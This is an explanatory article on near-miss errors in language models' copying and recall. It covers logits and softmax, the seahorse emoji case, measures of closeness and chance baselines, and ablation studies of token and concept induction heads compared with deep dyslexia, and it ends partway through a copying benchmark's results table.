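# Near-miss errors in language models' copying and recall

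## How a model picks its next token, and what "close" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, using all the text so far to compute which piece is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People use them to quote from documents, look up facts and compile references. The models sometimes make mistakes in these tasks, and very often the wrong output resembles the right one. For example, a model may replace one word of a quotation with a synonym, or credit a paper to a real author who didn't write it.

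A near-miss error is a wrong output that is closer to the correct one, on a stated measure, than a suitable chance baseline would be. Such errors are harder to notice than wild ones, because a reader who half remembers the right answer will tend to accept them. They are a common form of hallucination, which is model output stated as fact, or as faithful to a source, when it is neither. They may also be evidence of how models work, since an output close to the correct one seems to imply that the model had some information about it. How much a near miss implies depends on the measure and the baseline, so both need to be chosen carefully.

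### From text to scores

Models read and write in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A tokenizer cuts text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary. Developers usually build this vocabulary before training, using an algorithm that merges frequent character sequences. The cuts can look odd. For example, the tokenizer of Llama-2-7b, an open model from Meta, cuts "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" (*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, 2024). An error of one token can therefore change a whole word, a syllable or one digit of a number.

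The model turns each token into a list of numbers, typically several thousand long. It passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen, and each layer adds something to them. The list at a given position is that position's hidden state. The model predicts the next token from the last layer's hidden state at the end of the text.

Every token in the vocabulary has an output vector, a list of numbers as long as the hidden state. To score a token, the model multiplies each number in the hidden state by the matching number in the token's output vector and adds up the products. This sum, called the dot product, is the token's logit. A token gets a high logit when its output vector points in much the same direction as the hidden state. If two output vectors both point in the hidden state's direction, the longer one gets the higher logit, so it is a little loose to say that a model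 picks the "closest" token.

A function called the softmax then turns logits into probabilities. It raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total, so that the probability of token i is

p(i) = exp(logit of i) / sum of exp(logit of j) over all tokens j.

The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A token whose logit is 1 higher than another's is about 2.7 times as probable, and one whose logit is 4 higher is about 55 times as probable. The software running the model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process for the next token.

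The softmax divides a total probability of 1 among the tokens in the vocabulary, whatever the hidden state is, so it cannot return a blank. A model can write "I don't know" only if the tokens of that sentence get high scores.

### Copying and recalling

The information in a hidden state can come from two places. In copying from context, the model reproduces text that is present in its input, for instance a clause from a contract that the user has pasted in. In recall from weights, it produces text or facts that it learned in training and that the input doesn't contain. (The weights are the billions of numbers that training has set.)

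Copying relies on attention heads, which move information from earlier positions to the current one. The best understood kind for copying is the induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current context and promotes what followed it. Suppose a model is continuing a long letter that mentions "Mr Tolland" on its first page, the text has just reached "Mr" again, and each name is one token. In an early layer, one head has already marked every position with the token before it, so the position of "Tolland" is marked "preceded by Mr". In a later layer, the induction head uses the current token, "Mr", to find the position with that mark, and adds something to the current hidden state that raises the logit of "Tolland". This procedure doesn't depend on any information about who Tolland is, and it also works for random strings.

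*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* credits Elhage and colleagues (2021) with first describing these heads, which it calls token induction heads because they copy verbatim. It also describes a second kind, concept induction heads, which copy the representation of a whole word.

When a model recalls a fact from its weights, it has no earlier passage to copy from. The prompt "The capital of Mongolia is" doesn't contain "Ulaanbaatar", so the layers have to supply it from what the model learned in training. In both copying and recall, though, what the attention heads fetched and what the weights supplied go into one hidden state, which the model scores against one set of output vectors.

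In practice the routes can overlap. If a user pastes in a famous speech and asks for an exact copy, the model could produce a perfect result by copying from context or by recalling the speech from its weights. Replacing one noun in the pasted speech separates the two, because a model that copies will return the new noun, while a model that recalls will return the original. The route also affects how errors can be checked. A program can detect a copying error by comparing the output with the input, but for a recall error somebody has to find the right answer elsewhere.

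### A vocabulary of three words

A toy model might have a vocabulary of three tokens, each with an output vector of two numbers: (1, 0) for "canary", (0.8, 0.6) for "parrot", and (0, 1) for "college". All three vectors have length 1. "Canary" and "parrot" point in similar directions, about 37 degrees apart, while "college" is at a right angle to "canary".

Suppose that "canary" is the right next token and that the hidden state is (4, 0), which points straight at it. The logits are then

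- canary: 4 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 4
- parrot: 4 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 3.2
- college: 4 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0

and the softmax gives probabilities of about 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. Even here, with nothing wrong in the hidden state, a model that draws its tokens at random will write "parrot" almost one time in three.

Now suppose a disturbance changes the second number of the hidden state, making the state (4, y). The logit stays at 4 for "canary" and becomes 3.2 + 0.6y for "parrot" and y for "college".

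| Hidden state | canary | parrot | college | Most probable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 0) | 0.68 | 0.31 | 0.01 | canary |
| (4, 2) | 0.38 | 0.57 | 0.05 | parrot |
| (4, 5) | 0.08 | 0.71 | 0.21 | parrot |
| (4, 9) | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.60 | college |

"Parrot" overtakes "canary" when 3.2 + 0.6y exceeds 4, which happens once y passes 1.33. "College" overtakes "canary" once y passes 4, but it stays behind "parrot" until y exceeds 3.2 + 0.6y, which happens once y passes 8. If y were random noise with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, "parrot" would rank first about 9 percent of the time and "college" less than once in a trillion.

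The result holds for a disturbance in any direction, not only one that changes the second number. When all output vectors have length 1 and the hidden state has length L and points straight at the target, the smallest disturbance that ties a rival with the target has length L × sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle between their two output vectors. For "parrot" that is about 1.26 and for "college" about 2.83 (and "college" needs 3.58 to beat "parrot" as well). The required disturbance shrinks with the angle, which is the simplest reason to expect that a model whose hidden state is slightly off will produce similar tokens first. When the target is a token that the model should copy, the target's lead, here 4 minus 3.2, is called the source margin.

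The example assumes that related words have output vectors at small angles to each other. Training encourages this in real models, because words that fit the same contexts must score well against the same hidden states. But real output vectors differ in length, and real hidden states rarely point straight at the target. More importantly, the error may not come from noise. If an attention head fetches information from the wrong paragraph, it can push the hidden state a long way in one specific direction, and then "college" may easily score highest. The example shows only what noise with no preferred direction would do, so one has to look inside the model to find out whether noise caused a particular error.

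### The seahorse emoji

One well-known error prompted someone to investigate. Unicode, the standard that assigns each character a code, has no seahorse emoji. When people began asking chatbots for one in 2025, several produced other animals instead. heise's *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji* describes GPT-5 producing a string of horses, unicorns and sea creatures, with retractions in between, before suggesting a combination of symbols as a substitute.

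Theia Vogel examined the case in "Why do LLMs freak out over the seahorse emoji?", a 2025 essay on vgel.me that opens with answers from GPT-5 Instant, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. To see what happens before the output appears, Vogel used the logit lens, a technique that nostalgebraist (2020) introduced in *interpreting GPT*. A model scores its last hidden state against the output vectors by multiplication, and mlx.void.app's *The logit lens* points out that the same multiplication can also be applied to earlier hidden states. The technique therefore takes the hidden state from a middle layer, rescales it as the model would at the end, and scores it against the same output vectors. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains the result as the token the model would produce if the remaining layers added nothing.

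Spicker (2026), in *The Model Has No Seahorse*, reports what Vogel found this way. In the late layers, the model builds up something that functions as "seahorse" plus "emoji", as one would expect on the way to a correct answer. At the scoring step, no output vector corresponds to that combination, so some other emoji gets the highest logit and the software prints it. The blog post *Is there a seahorse emoji?* passes on much the same explanation from Brian Huang. To output any word, Huang explains, the model has to construct a hidden state similar to that word's output vector. For the seahorse emoji it combines "seahorse" and "emoji", but the nearest output vector belongs to a fish. In the three-word model, this would be a hidden state that points accurately at a place where there is no token.

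This account is probably right as far as it goes, but part of it is inference. The logit lens shows which tokens a layer favours, but not whether the model chose the fish because the fish's output vector lay nearest to the "seahorse plus emoji" state. One could check that by computing the angles. Tokenizers also often split an emoji into several tokens, each standing for one or more of the bytes in which computers store it. The fish and horse face emojis take four bytes each, and the first three are identical. A model could therefore produce most of an animal emoji before any token determines the species, so an explanation based on a single nearest token may be too simple.

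A competing explanation is that the models have learned that the emoji exists. In a passage that duncan.dev's *llms and the seahorse emoji* quotes, Vogel suggests that models may hold this belief because so many people in the training data do, or because Unicode has so many other sea animals that a seahorse is a reasonable guess. Many people are sure they remember the emoji, and a formal proposal for one was rejected in 2018. If this explanation is right, nothing special goes wrong at the output step, and the error comes from false information in the model's weights.

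Answers in plain words are the best evidence for this second reading because they don't require the missing symbol. The company Opper polled six models in *Is there a seahorse emoji*, and all six voted yes. GPT-4o said the emoji exists and described it as a small, stylized seahorse, without printing any emoji. Claude Opus 4.5 printed a squid and then retracted its claim. In another Opper poll, *is there a seahorse emoji*, the later models Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 correctly said the emoji doesn't exist, while GPT-5 said it does. These are single answers, so they are weak evidence of how often each model errs. But they count against Spicker's argument that the models' knowledge of the world is correct here and only the output vocabulary falls short, because a model that states in a full English sentence that Unicode includes a seahorse is wrong about the world.

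The two readings explain different parts of the error, so they don't really compete. The false fact explains why the answer begins with "yes", since a model that has learned the truth never tries to produce the symbol. It doesn't explain why a fish or a horse follows, which requires something like Vogel's account.

### Five measures of closeness

Wrong answers can be close to the target in different ways. A fish resembles a seahorse because both live in the sea, while a horse resembles it mainly because of the name. For errors in copying and recall, at least five measures of closeness are in use.

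Closeness in spelling is the easiest to compute, usually as edit distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one string into the other. Closeness in meaning is how similar two texts are in sense. Researchers measure it by asking people or by having a separate model turn each text into a vector and taking the angle between the vectors. Closeness of position applies only to copying. It is the number of tokens, lines or list items between the place the model should have copied from and the place where the wrong output appears in the source. Closeness of category means that two things are of the same kind, such as two cities or two dates. Closeness in numerical value is the difference or ratio between two numbers.

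A single error can be close in one of these senses and far in another. For example, a document might contain a table of forty towns and their populations. The first row lists Arden with 1,900 inhabitants, the second lists Belmont with 2,050, and the last lists Yarrow with 7,900. A user asks for the population of Arden, and the model answers 7,900.

| Measure | 7,900 in place of 1,900 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
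| Spelling | One digit substituted | Close |
| Meaning | The two sentences differ in one figure, but one describes a village and the other a small town | Depends on who or what is judging |
| Position | 39 rows away | Far |
| Category | Also the population of a town in the same table | Close |
| Numerical value | 6,000 too many, over four times the right figure | Far |

If the model had answered 2,050, most of the verdicts would have been reversed. That figure is in the next row and only 150 too high, but it is three edits away from 1,900. Someone who chooses the measure after seeing the error can call either answer a near miss, so the measure has to be chosen first.

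Each measure also suggests a different cause. An answer from the neighbouring row suggests that an attention head may have attended to a position near the right one, and an answer with one wrong digit suggests that the model may have chosen a single wrong token. The output alone can't show whether 7,900 is a one-digit error that happens to match Yarrow's figure or is Yarrow's figure, copied from the wrong end of the table.

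Closeness in the three-word example was an angle between output vectors inside the model, which is different from all five of these measures. Someone with access to the weights can measure that angle, but most studies of wrong quotations, facts and references work from the printed output. When they conclude that the right answer was nearby in the model's internal space, they are inferring it from one of the outside measures.

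### What closeness has to beat

Even if the measure is fixed in advance and the errors score as close, this proves very little, because almost any sensible guess is close to the right answer. Someone who is asked who wrote a certain Victorian novel, and has never heard of it, will name a Victorian novelist. The answer will be in the right category, the right century and probably the right country, but the person can infer all of that from the question without knowing anything about the actual author.

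Wrong answers can resemble right ones by chance. Suppose the correct answers to a set of questions are years spread evenly over the twentieth century, and a model has learned only this range and guesses years from it at random. Its guesses will miss by 33 years on average, and about 19 percent will fall within ten years of the right answer. Of the 99 wrong years available for any question, 18 differ from the right one in a single digit. So if 18 percent of a model's wrong dates were one digit off, random guessing within the century would explain it.

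When a model writes a common word in place of the right one, it may do so because the word is common and would be a leading candidate in many other sentences too. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) studies hubness, the tendency in spaces of many dimensions for a few points to be among the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of others. It finds a high degree of hubness in the comparison a model uses to score its next token. The hubs are frequent tokens, adjusted to the context, that often appear among the likely candidates. The paper treats this as a reasonable guessing strategy that needs no correction.

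In the same paper, Nielsen and colleagues found nuisance hubs when they used other distance computations on the models' representations. Such hubs can mislead anyone who measures closeness inside the model. If a token is a hub, it counts as a neighbour of nearly everything, so finding it among the right answer's neighbours gives us no information about that answer.

Tools that read hidden states can go wrong in a similar way. *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tested the J-Lens, an alternative to the logit lens, on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. According to the post, a lens can score well by only predicting common tokens such as commas and spaces. In one test, the J-Lens appeared to do better at 7 of 11 layers, but its top predictions across all the prompts included only nine different tokens, all generic filler.

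The examples are also selective, because people share the errors that strike them. A chatbot that offers a horse for a seahorse is funnier than one that prints a broken character. Without a count of all errors, these examples can't show that errors tend to be close.

A fair baseline for chance should include all the information a guesser could have except the right answer. Comparing a wrong output with a random token from the vocabulary makes the model look far too good, since nearly any English noun is closer to "canary" than the average token is. Comparing it with random members of the same category, matched for frequency, is better. Usually it is better still to shuffle the questions the model got wrong, comparing each wrong answer with the right answer to another question in the set. The shuffled pairs have the same categories, range of values and share of common words as the real ones.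 If wrong birth years are 6 years off on average when paired with their own targets and 30 years off when shuffled, the errors carry information about the particular person, which they wouldn't if both averages were about 30. The questions have to be alike for this to work, because in a set that mixed medieval kings with living athletes, a model could do better than the shuffled pairs by knowing only the century.

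A more direct test for copying from context is to remove the source passage from the prompt and see what the model writes. For example, if the passage says that the widow kept a canary in a cage by the window, and the model writes "parrot" instead of "canary", the error looks like a near miss in meaning. But a model given only "the widow kept a" and "in a cage by the window" may well write "parrot" too. Only resemblance beyond what such guesses produce can come from the passage. Another test keeps the passage but replaces "canary" with "ferret". If the errors then shift towards weasels and stoats, the source word is influencing them. If the model still writes "parrot", the rest of the sentence is producing the error.

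## Copying by meaning when the exact-copying parts are disabled

A person can copy a sentence letter by letter, or read a few words at a time and write them down from memory. Copying by letters is slower, but it works for any string, including nonsense. Someone copying by words needs the text to make sense and may write "on" for "upon" without noticing. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) argue that language models copy in both ways, using different attention heads for each. When they disabled the heads for exact copying, models that had just reproduced a passage perfectly began to paraphrase it. The researchers caused these near-miss errors on purpose, so they knew which parts of the model were disabled when the errors occurred.

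The study used four open models, all small by current standards, with roughly 7 to 8 billion weights each: Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. The first three behaved more like one another than like Pythia.

### Finding the two kinds of head

Long words usually take several tokens, so a token induction head has to copy them token by token. For example, if a tokenizer splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing", the head first promotes "w", then "ax", then "wing". A concept induction head, which copies the representation of a whole word, should already carry information about "ax" when the model is about to write "w". Feucht and colleagues used this difference to find concept induction heads.

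They start with a clean prompt. It contains a string of random tokens followed by "waxwing", then a line break, then the same random tokens again and a single "w". A model that copies will continue with "ax". They then make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so that there is no "waxwing" left to copy. They run the model on the clean prompt and save the output of one attention head at the last random token, just before the final "w". Then they run it on the corrupted prompt and insert the saved output at the same position, a technique called patching. If "ax" becomes more probable, the head was carrying information about "ax" one step before the model needed it. Averaging over many names and phrases gives the head's score:

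concept copying score = average of [P(second token of the name, head patched) − P(second token of the name, head not patched)]

The names were 1,024 subjects from CounterFact, a dataset of factual statements. To find token heads, the researchers put random tokens in place of the name and measured the very next token instead:

token copying score = average of [P(first random token, head patched) − P(first random token, head not patched)]

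Heads that score high on one measure mostly don't score high on the other. Across all heads, the two scores are uncorrelated in Llama-3-8b and negatively correlated in the other three models. Concept heads cluster in the early-middle layers, while token heads are more scattered and more often in late layers.

A head could also get a high concept score by copying several tokens ahead, whether or not they form a word. To check this, the researchers patched heads on random strings and measured the probability of the second token. Some heads raised it, but the largest effect was at most a third as large as with names. Single heads have small effects even on the concept score. The strongest concept head in Llama-2-7b raised the probability of the second token by 0.11 percentage points, and the second strongest raised it by roughly a tenth of that. The scores are therefore good for ranking heads,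 but they don't measure how much copying depends on those heads.

The two kinds of head also attend to different places. Suppose Llama-2-7b is about to copy "windowpane", which is split into the tokens "window", "p" and "ane". Its token heads attend to "window", the next token to copy, and its concept heads attend to "ane", the end of the word. Earlier research found that models tend to store the meaning of a multi-token word at its last token, the first position where the whole word is available. Across the heads of Llama-2-7b, the token copying score correlates at 0.63 with attention to the next token, and the concept copying score correlates at 0.44 with attention to the last token of the word. These correlations are moderate, and some heads copy both tokens and concepts. One of the strongest token heads in Llama-2-7b also attends to "ane". In OLMo-2-7b, some of the best concept heads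 had high token copying scores earlier in training, so concept heads may develop from token heads.

### Disabling each kind

To see how much copying depends on these heads, the researchers disabled (ablated) them in groups, starting from the top of one ranking or the other. They replaced each head's output at every position with its average output over 1,024 random documents.

They tested the damaged models on vocabulary lists. A prompt gives ten numbered words, followed by a second numbered list that stops just before the tenth item, and the model has to supply that item. In some versions the second list translates the first into English or gives synonyms or antonyms. In others it changes the words to capitals, repeats them exactly, or repeats items made of random tokens. Each task had 1,024 prompts, and an answer counted as correct if its first token was correct. The results for Llama-2-7b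 were:

| Task | Token heads disabled | Concept heads disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Copying nonsense | Fails | Little change |
| Translation, synonyms, antonyms | Little change | Accuracy drops sharply |
| Copying English words | Little change | Little change |
| Changing to capitals | Little change | Little change |

The table suggests that nonsense can only go through the token heads and translation only through the concept heads, while an English word can take either route. Psychologists call this pattern of results a double dissociation, and they have long argued about what it proves. Chater, a psychologist, argues that double dissociations can appear even in a fully distributed system, one without separate parts. The table alone therefore wouldn't establish two routes, but the patching and attention results strengthen the case because they also support two routes and don't rely on damage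 to the model.

Disabling a head can ruin translation even if the head doesn't carry meaning. Some heads, called function vector heads, represent which task the model is doing, and translation fails without them too. To separate the two roles, Feucht and colleagues took the outputs of the concept heads while Llama-2-7b was translating the Spanish "niño" into Italian, and inserted them while it was translating another word from Japanese into Chinese. The model then wrote the Chinese word for "child". In a similar test with other languages, patching the function vector heads changed the output language but kept the original meaning. Concept heads therefore seem to carry a word's meaning without determining which word expresses it, which is consistent with the model producing synonyms when it copies through these heads alone.

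The other models fit this pattern less closely. Llama-3-8b seems to use both kinds of head for capitals. In OLMo-2-7b, disabling concept heads also damages the copying of nonsense. The biggest exception is Pythia-6.9b, where disabling token heads damages translation, synonyms and antonyms as well. Feucht and colleagues say they have no good explanation, but they suggest that the two routes may be partly fused in Pythia, which was trained on 0.3 trillion tokens, compared with at least 2 trillion for each of the others.

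When the researchers repeated the test on Llama-2-7b with single-token words, disabling concept heads harmed translation less. There is less difference between copying a token and copying a word when the word is a single token, as many common English words are.

### What the models wrote instead

The paraphrases came from a simpler demonstration. The researchers showed a model the same passage twice to encourage copying, then let it continue with its 32 strongest token heads disabled, about 3 percent of its heads. They chose 32 because disabling that many was enough to produce paraphrases without stopping the copying altogether.

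One passage was a 29-word sentence from Vladimir Nabokov's novel *Pale Fire*, in which the narrator has been rereading his notes on a poem. The intact Llama-2-7b copied it perfectly. With the token heads disabled, it changed "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines" and "in many cases" to "many times". It also left out "not without pleasure" and moved the "opalescent light" to the end of the sentence.

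Of the 25 words in this version, 21 come from the original. The model replaced only one noun with a synonym, "times" for "cases", and most of the change comes from what it left out or moved. Feucht and colleagues note on their project page that much of the rephrasing happens at the level of phrases. The output is close to the source in meaning, but its edit distance from the source is much larger than that of a sentence with one word swapped.

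The model could hardly have guessed this text without the source, since few sentences about rereading one's comments go on to mention opalescent light or a fiery orb. But the novel may have been in the training data, so the model could have drawn on its weights as well as on the prompt. A newly written sentence would have been a cleaner test.

The other models' copies differed more from the original. OLMo-2-7b kept the vocabulary but had the narrator reread the poet's lines instead of his own comments, which misreports the original. Pythia-6.9b began accurately but then added that the narrator had found the comments generally true and agreed with them, which isn't in the source. When the researchers disabled only 16 of Pythia-6.9b's heads and gave it more of the sentence to start from, it copied almost word for word.

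They also tried a short Python loop that collects every second item of a list, starting with the first. Llama-3-8b rewrote the loop as an equivalent single line in more compact notation. This is probably the best example of copying by meaning, because the program behaves the same even though its characters differ. It was also the only success. Llama-2-7b produced a compact line too, but its version treats the list as a list of lists and wouldn't do the same job.

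Given a plain word list to copy, Llama-3-8b reproduced the words but dropped the numbers. The list began with "hospital", "visage" and "unlucky", and Llama-2-7b instead wrote sentences about a woman in hospital after an unlucky accident, her face in bandages. It seems to have replaced "visage" with "face", though a story about an accident might well mention a face anyway. OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b copied none of the words and wrote strings of phrases such as "English to French".

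### Deep dyslexia

Feucht and colleagues took the idea of two routes from the dual-route theory of reading in psychology. The theory holds that a reader can turn letters into sounds by rule, which works even for invented words, or can recognise a familiar word as a whole and use its meaning to reach its pronunciation. Some people lose the letter-to-sound route after a brain injury. In 1966 the psychologists John Marshall and Freda Newcombe described a patient who read CANARY aloud as "parrot" and COLLEGE as "school". This condition is now called deep dyslexia, and the project page describes disabling token heads as "giving the model deep dyslexia".

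The comparison extends beyond synonyms, since people with deep dyslexia can't read invented words aloud and Llama-2-7b can't copy nonsense once its token heads are disabled. But *Deep Dyslexia* (Plaut and Shallice, 1993) discusses twelve symptoms, listed by the psychologist Max Coltheart, that include other errors. Nearly all patients who misread words by meaning also confuse words that look alike, such as reading SCANDAL as "sandals", and the model's paraphrases contain no errors of this kind. These patients also misread endings, as in "class" for CLASSIFY, and find abstract words harder than concrete ones.

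If the route through meaning were intact, it should still be able to tell a canary from a parrot. Some researchers therefore think that deep dyslexia involves a further fault in that route, a view Plaut and Shallice mention. The ablated language models were not meant to have such a fault, because the researchers left the concept heads alone.

### A small network that misread words

Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice tested a version of the damaged-meaning idea in 1991. They built a neural network with only one route, from spelling to meaning, and damaged it in various places. Plaut and Shallice describe it in detail.

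The network learned 40 words of three or four letters, eight in each of five categories: indoor objects, animals, body parts, foods and outdoor objects. It had 28 input units for letters in particular positions. These fed 40 intermediate units, which fed 68 units for features of meaning, such as "has legs" or "found on farms". Each word had about 15 of these features. Another 60 "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units. The network had about 3,300 connections, only a quarter of those possible between layers. Hinton and Shallice trained it until every meaning unit was within 0.1 of its correct value for every word, which took about 1,000 passes through the list.

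They then removed units or connections at random, or added noise to the connection weights, and presented all 40 words ten times for each type and severity of damage. The network's output was a pattern of 68 numbers. To turn this into a word, they compared it with the correct pattern for each word, using the cosine of the angle between the two patterns, which is 1 when both point in the same direction. The best match counted as the network's answer if its cosine was above 0.8 and at least 0.05 higher than that of any other word. Otherwise they recorded no answer.

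A wrong answer counted as visually similar if it shared at least one letter with the target and as semantically similar if it came from the same category. With such loose criteria, many errors would be "similar" by chance. Plaut and Shallice give the rates for random pairs of words, from which one can work out what a network giving random wrong answers would produce:

| Kind of error | Example for CAT | Share of random errors |
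|---|---|---|
| Visual only | cot | About 30% |
| Semantic only | dog | About 12% |
| Both | rat | About 6% |
| Neither | mug | About 52% |

The damaged network made more visual, semantic and mixed errors, relative to unrelated errors, than chance predicts. This was true wherever the damage was, except in the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units. For all but one type of damage, mixed errors were also more common than they would be if similarity of spelling and similarity of meaning arose independently. Damage near the letters produced relatively more visual errors and damage near the meanings produced relatively more semantic ones, but damage almost anywhere produced both, so an error of either kind couldn't show where the damage was.

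Even when the network gave no answer, its output was often close to the right one. With all the connections from meaning units to clean-up units removed, it got 40 percent of the words right. In 91.7 percent of the cases without an answer, its output was still closer to the right category than to any other, against 20 percent by chance. Within the category, the right word was the closest in 87.5 percent of cases, against 12.5 percent by chance. These figures directly measure how close the network's output was to the right answer, although in a space of meanings that the researchers designed themselves.

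A single fault can cause confusions of both spelling and meaning because of how the network arrives at a meaning. The letters first produce a rough pattern in the meaning units. The meaning and clean-up units then adjust one another over several steps until the pattern reaches a familiar meaning. This stable end point is called an attractor, and the starting patterns that lead to it form its basin. CAT and COT look alike, so they start from similar patterns, and the network has to learn basins that lead them to different meanings. Damage shifts the boundaries between basins, so CAT may end up as "cot", because the two start close together, or as "dog", because the two meanings are close together.

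Plaut and Shallice tried other designs and found much the same errors, as long as there were attractors after the point of damage. More severe damage produced more errors overall and a larger share of unrelated ones. Similarly, in the three-word example in the first section, "college" replaces "parrot" as the disturbance grows.

This explanation doesn't carry over directly to language models. Plaut and Shallice point out that a network can't develop attractors if signals pass through it only once, from input to output, which is how a language model processes each token. A language model must output a token from a fixed vocabulary, so a slightly wrong hidden state still produces a valid word, but the model chooses that word at the output rather than correcting the state gradually. Plaut and Shallice's network also made errors of meaning without ever having a separate route for exact copying,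 so such errors don't require the loss of one. A synonym in a language model's copy could come from either weak token heads or a fault in the part that handles meaning.

### Separate geometries of meaning and spelling

Hinton and Shallice chose their 68 features by hand. In a language model, researchers have to find the space of meanings among everything else that a hidden state contains. The heads themselves offer a way to do this. When an attention head attends to a position, two of its weight matrices, V and O, determine what it takes from the hidden state there and passes on. Multiplying the hidden state by the product OV therefore extracts the information that this head would copy. Adding up the products for many heads of one kind gives what Feucht and colleagues call a lens:

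concept lens = sum of OV over the top concept heads

token lens = sum of OV over the top token heads

Applying the concept lens to the last token of "cardinals" and decoding the result with the logit lens produced words related to sports, the Catholic Church or birds, depending on the rest of the prompt.

*Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* uses both lenses, each built from 80 heads of Llama-2-7b, to test whether relations between words correspond to consistent directions. If they do, subtracting the vector for Greece from the vector for Athens and adding the one for China should give something close to Beijing. Feucht (2026), in *Concept Heads for Vector Arithmetic*, explains that single-token vectors aren't enough because many words consist of several tokens. The experiment therefore places each word after a fixed phrase such as "She travelled to" and takes the hidden state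 at the word's last token.

For analogies with answers such as Beijing, the correct answer was the nearest neighbour 47 percent of the time with raw hidden states and 80 percent with the concept lens, which is about as accurate as the model itself when given five examples. The token lens worked better for spelling and grammar. On analogies such as coding − code + dance = dancing, the project page for *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces* gives an accuracy of about 80 percent with the token lens and about 30 percent without it. Plural nouns worked with both lenses, perhaps because "cows" differs from "cow" in meaning as well as spelling, while plural verbs worked only with the token lens.

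The lenses seem to use only a small part of the model's hidden-state space. A hidden state in Llama-2-7b has 4,096 dimensions, but the researchers could reduce each lens to 256 without losing accuracy on the tasks they tested. This fits the idea that the two kinds of head use different information from the same hidden state.

It is plausible, though the experiment didn't measure it, that "cases" and "times" lie close together in the concept space and further apart in the token space, so that disabling the token heads removes what distinguishes them. The concept heads would then raise the logits of both words, and the token heads would supply much of the source margin. The experiment tested analogies, and it looked for the nearest neighbour only among the words in each task's dataset. Beijing, for example, was compared only with other places. When an analogy failed, the nearest neighbour was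 often one of the words used in the sum, which is little evidence of what a model would write by mistake. For adverbs, comparatives and superlatives, a lens made from all the attention heads did at least as well as the specialised ones.

### From disabled heads to ordinary errors

These results are limited evidence about the errors of an undamaged model. They show that a model can still copy information about meaning when its token heads, which do the exact copying, are disabled, and that the output can then be a paraphrase. They don't show how often this happens. There are only a handful of example paraphrases, and the researchers chose how many heads to disable based on what brought out the effect. Estimating a rate would require running many new sentences and scoring the changes on a measure fixed in advance. Disabling 32 randomly chosen heads on the same sentences would show how much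 of the paraphrasing is specific to disabling token heads.

The vocabulary lists are the better evidence, with 1,024 prompts per task. Llama-2-7b still copied English words when its token heads were disabled, so the concept route can usually recover the exact word, and briefly losing the token route needn't cause an error. The list task does make this easy, since the prompt gives nine items already copied correctly and the model has to supply only the tenth. In a free sentence, the model can also change the order or choose another construction, and then it is no longer following the original word by word.

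An ordinary slip would probably also look different, with one wrong word in an otherwise exact copy rather than a rearranged sentence. Ablation disables the heads throughout the passage, but if they failed at one point in an intact model, they would be working again at the next token.

Such a word could also come from ordinary prediction. "Comments on" is the usual English phrase and "comments to" is rare, so a model that made little use of the source would also tend to write "on". Disabling token heads weakens the influence of the exact wording, so general patterns of English can have more influence on the output. Some of what looks like copying by meaning may therefore be ordinary prediction.

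Psychologists faced a similar problem in extending findings from brain-damaged patients to healthy readers. In *Connectionist Modelling of Word Recognition*, McLeod, Plaut and Shallice (2001) compared a network with healthy adults trying to read degraded words. The network reproduced a paradoxical pattern in the adults' errors, which the researchers traced to its attractors. They took this as a sign that healthy adults may read for meaning in a way similar to the network's.

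For language models, a comparable test would begin with slips that an intact model makes. One could measure how much the token heads add to the source margin at the token where a slip occurs, and compare this with how much they add at nearby tokens that the model copied correctly. One could also patch in the token heads' outputs from a run where the model copied the same word correctly. If that restored the right word, and patching other heads didn't, weak token heads would be a good explanation for that slip.

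## Copying exact passages from a document

A model with no heads disabled usually copies most of a passage correctly, so researchers need many copies to find the errors. *When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark built to find them, released in October 2026. Each test gives an intact model a document and asks it to copy part of it character for character. The success rate ranged from 6 to 99 percent, depending on the model and the kind of text.

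### Contracts, papers, code and keys

The contract task uses agreements that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. The model has to find several clauses by their headings and return their full text as a JSON object, a machine-readable format that pairs each clause with a label. In the literature task, the model returns a passage from a biomedical article, such as a laboratory procedure, given the passage's opening words. In the code task, it briefly explains a block of Python from a well-known open-source project and then reproduces the block. The last task uses invented private keys, long strings of random letters, digits and symbols. Neither grammar nor meaning helps the model predict the next character of a key, so it has to copy the key from context.

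Zhang and colleagues counted a copy as correct only if it matched the original exactly, so a single wrong comma was a failure. They ignored only blank lines and spaces at either end and, for code, differences in overall indentation. They tested three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Ministral-8B) and three models through the developers' own services. Of the latter, GPT-4.1-nano and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite are cheap models from 2025, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro is a large model from 2026. The software always chose the most probable token. The table gives the percentage of exact matches.

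| Model | Contracts (141 tests) | Literature (145) | Code (229) | Random keys (250) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 5.7 | 68.3 | 54.2 | 53.6 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 | 77.2 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 60.3 |
| Ministral-8B | 19.2 | 41.4 | 96.1 | 42.8 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.3 | 80.0 | 65.5 | 81.2 | 65.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 41.8 | 80.0 | 90.8 | 78.4 | 72.8 |
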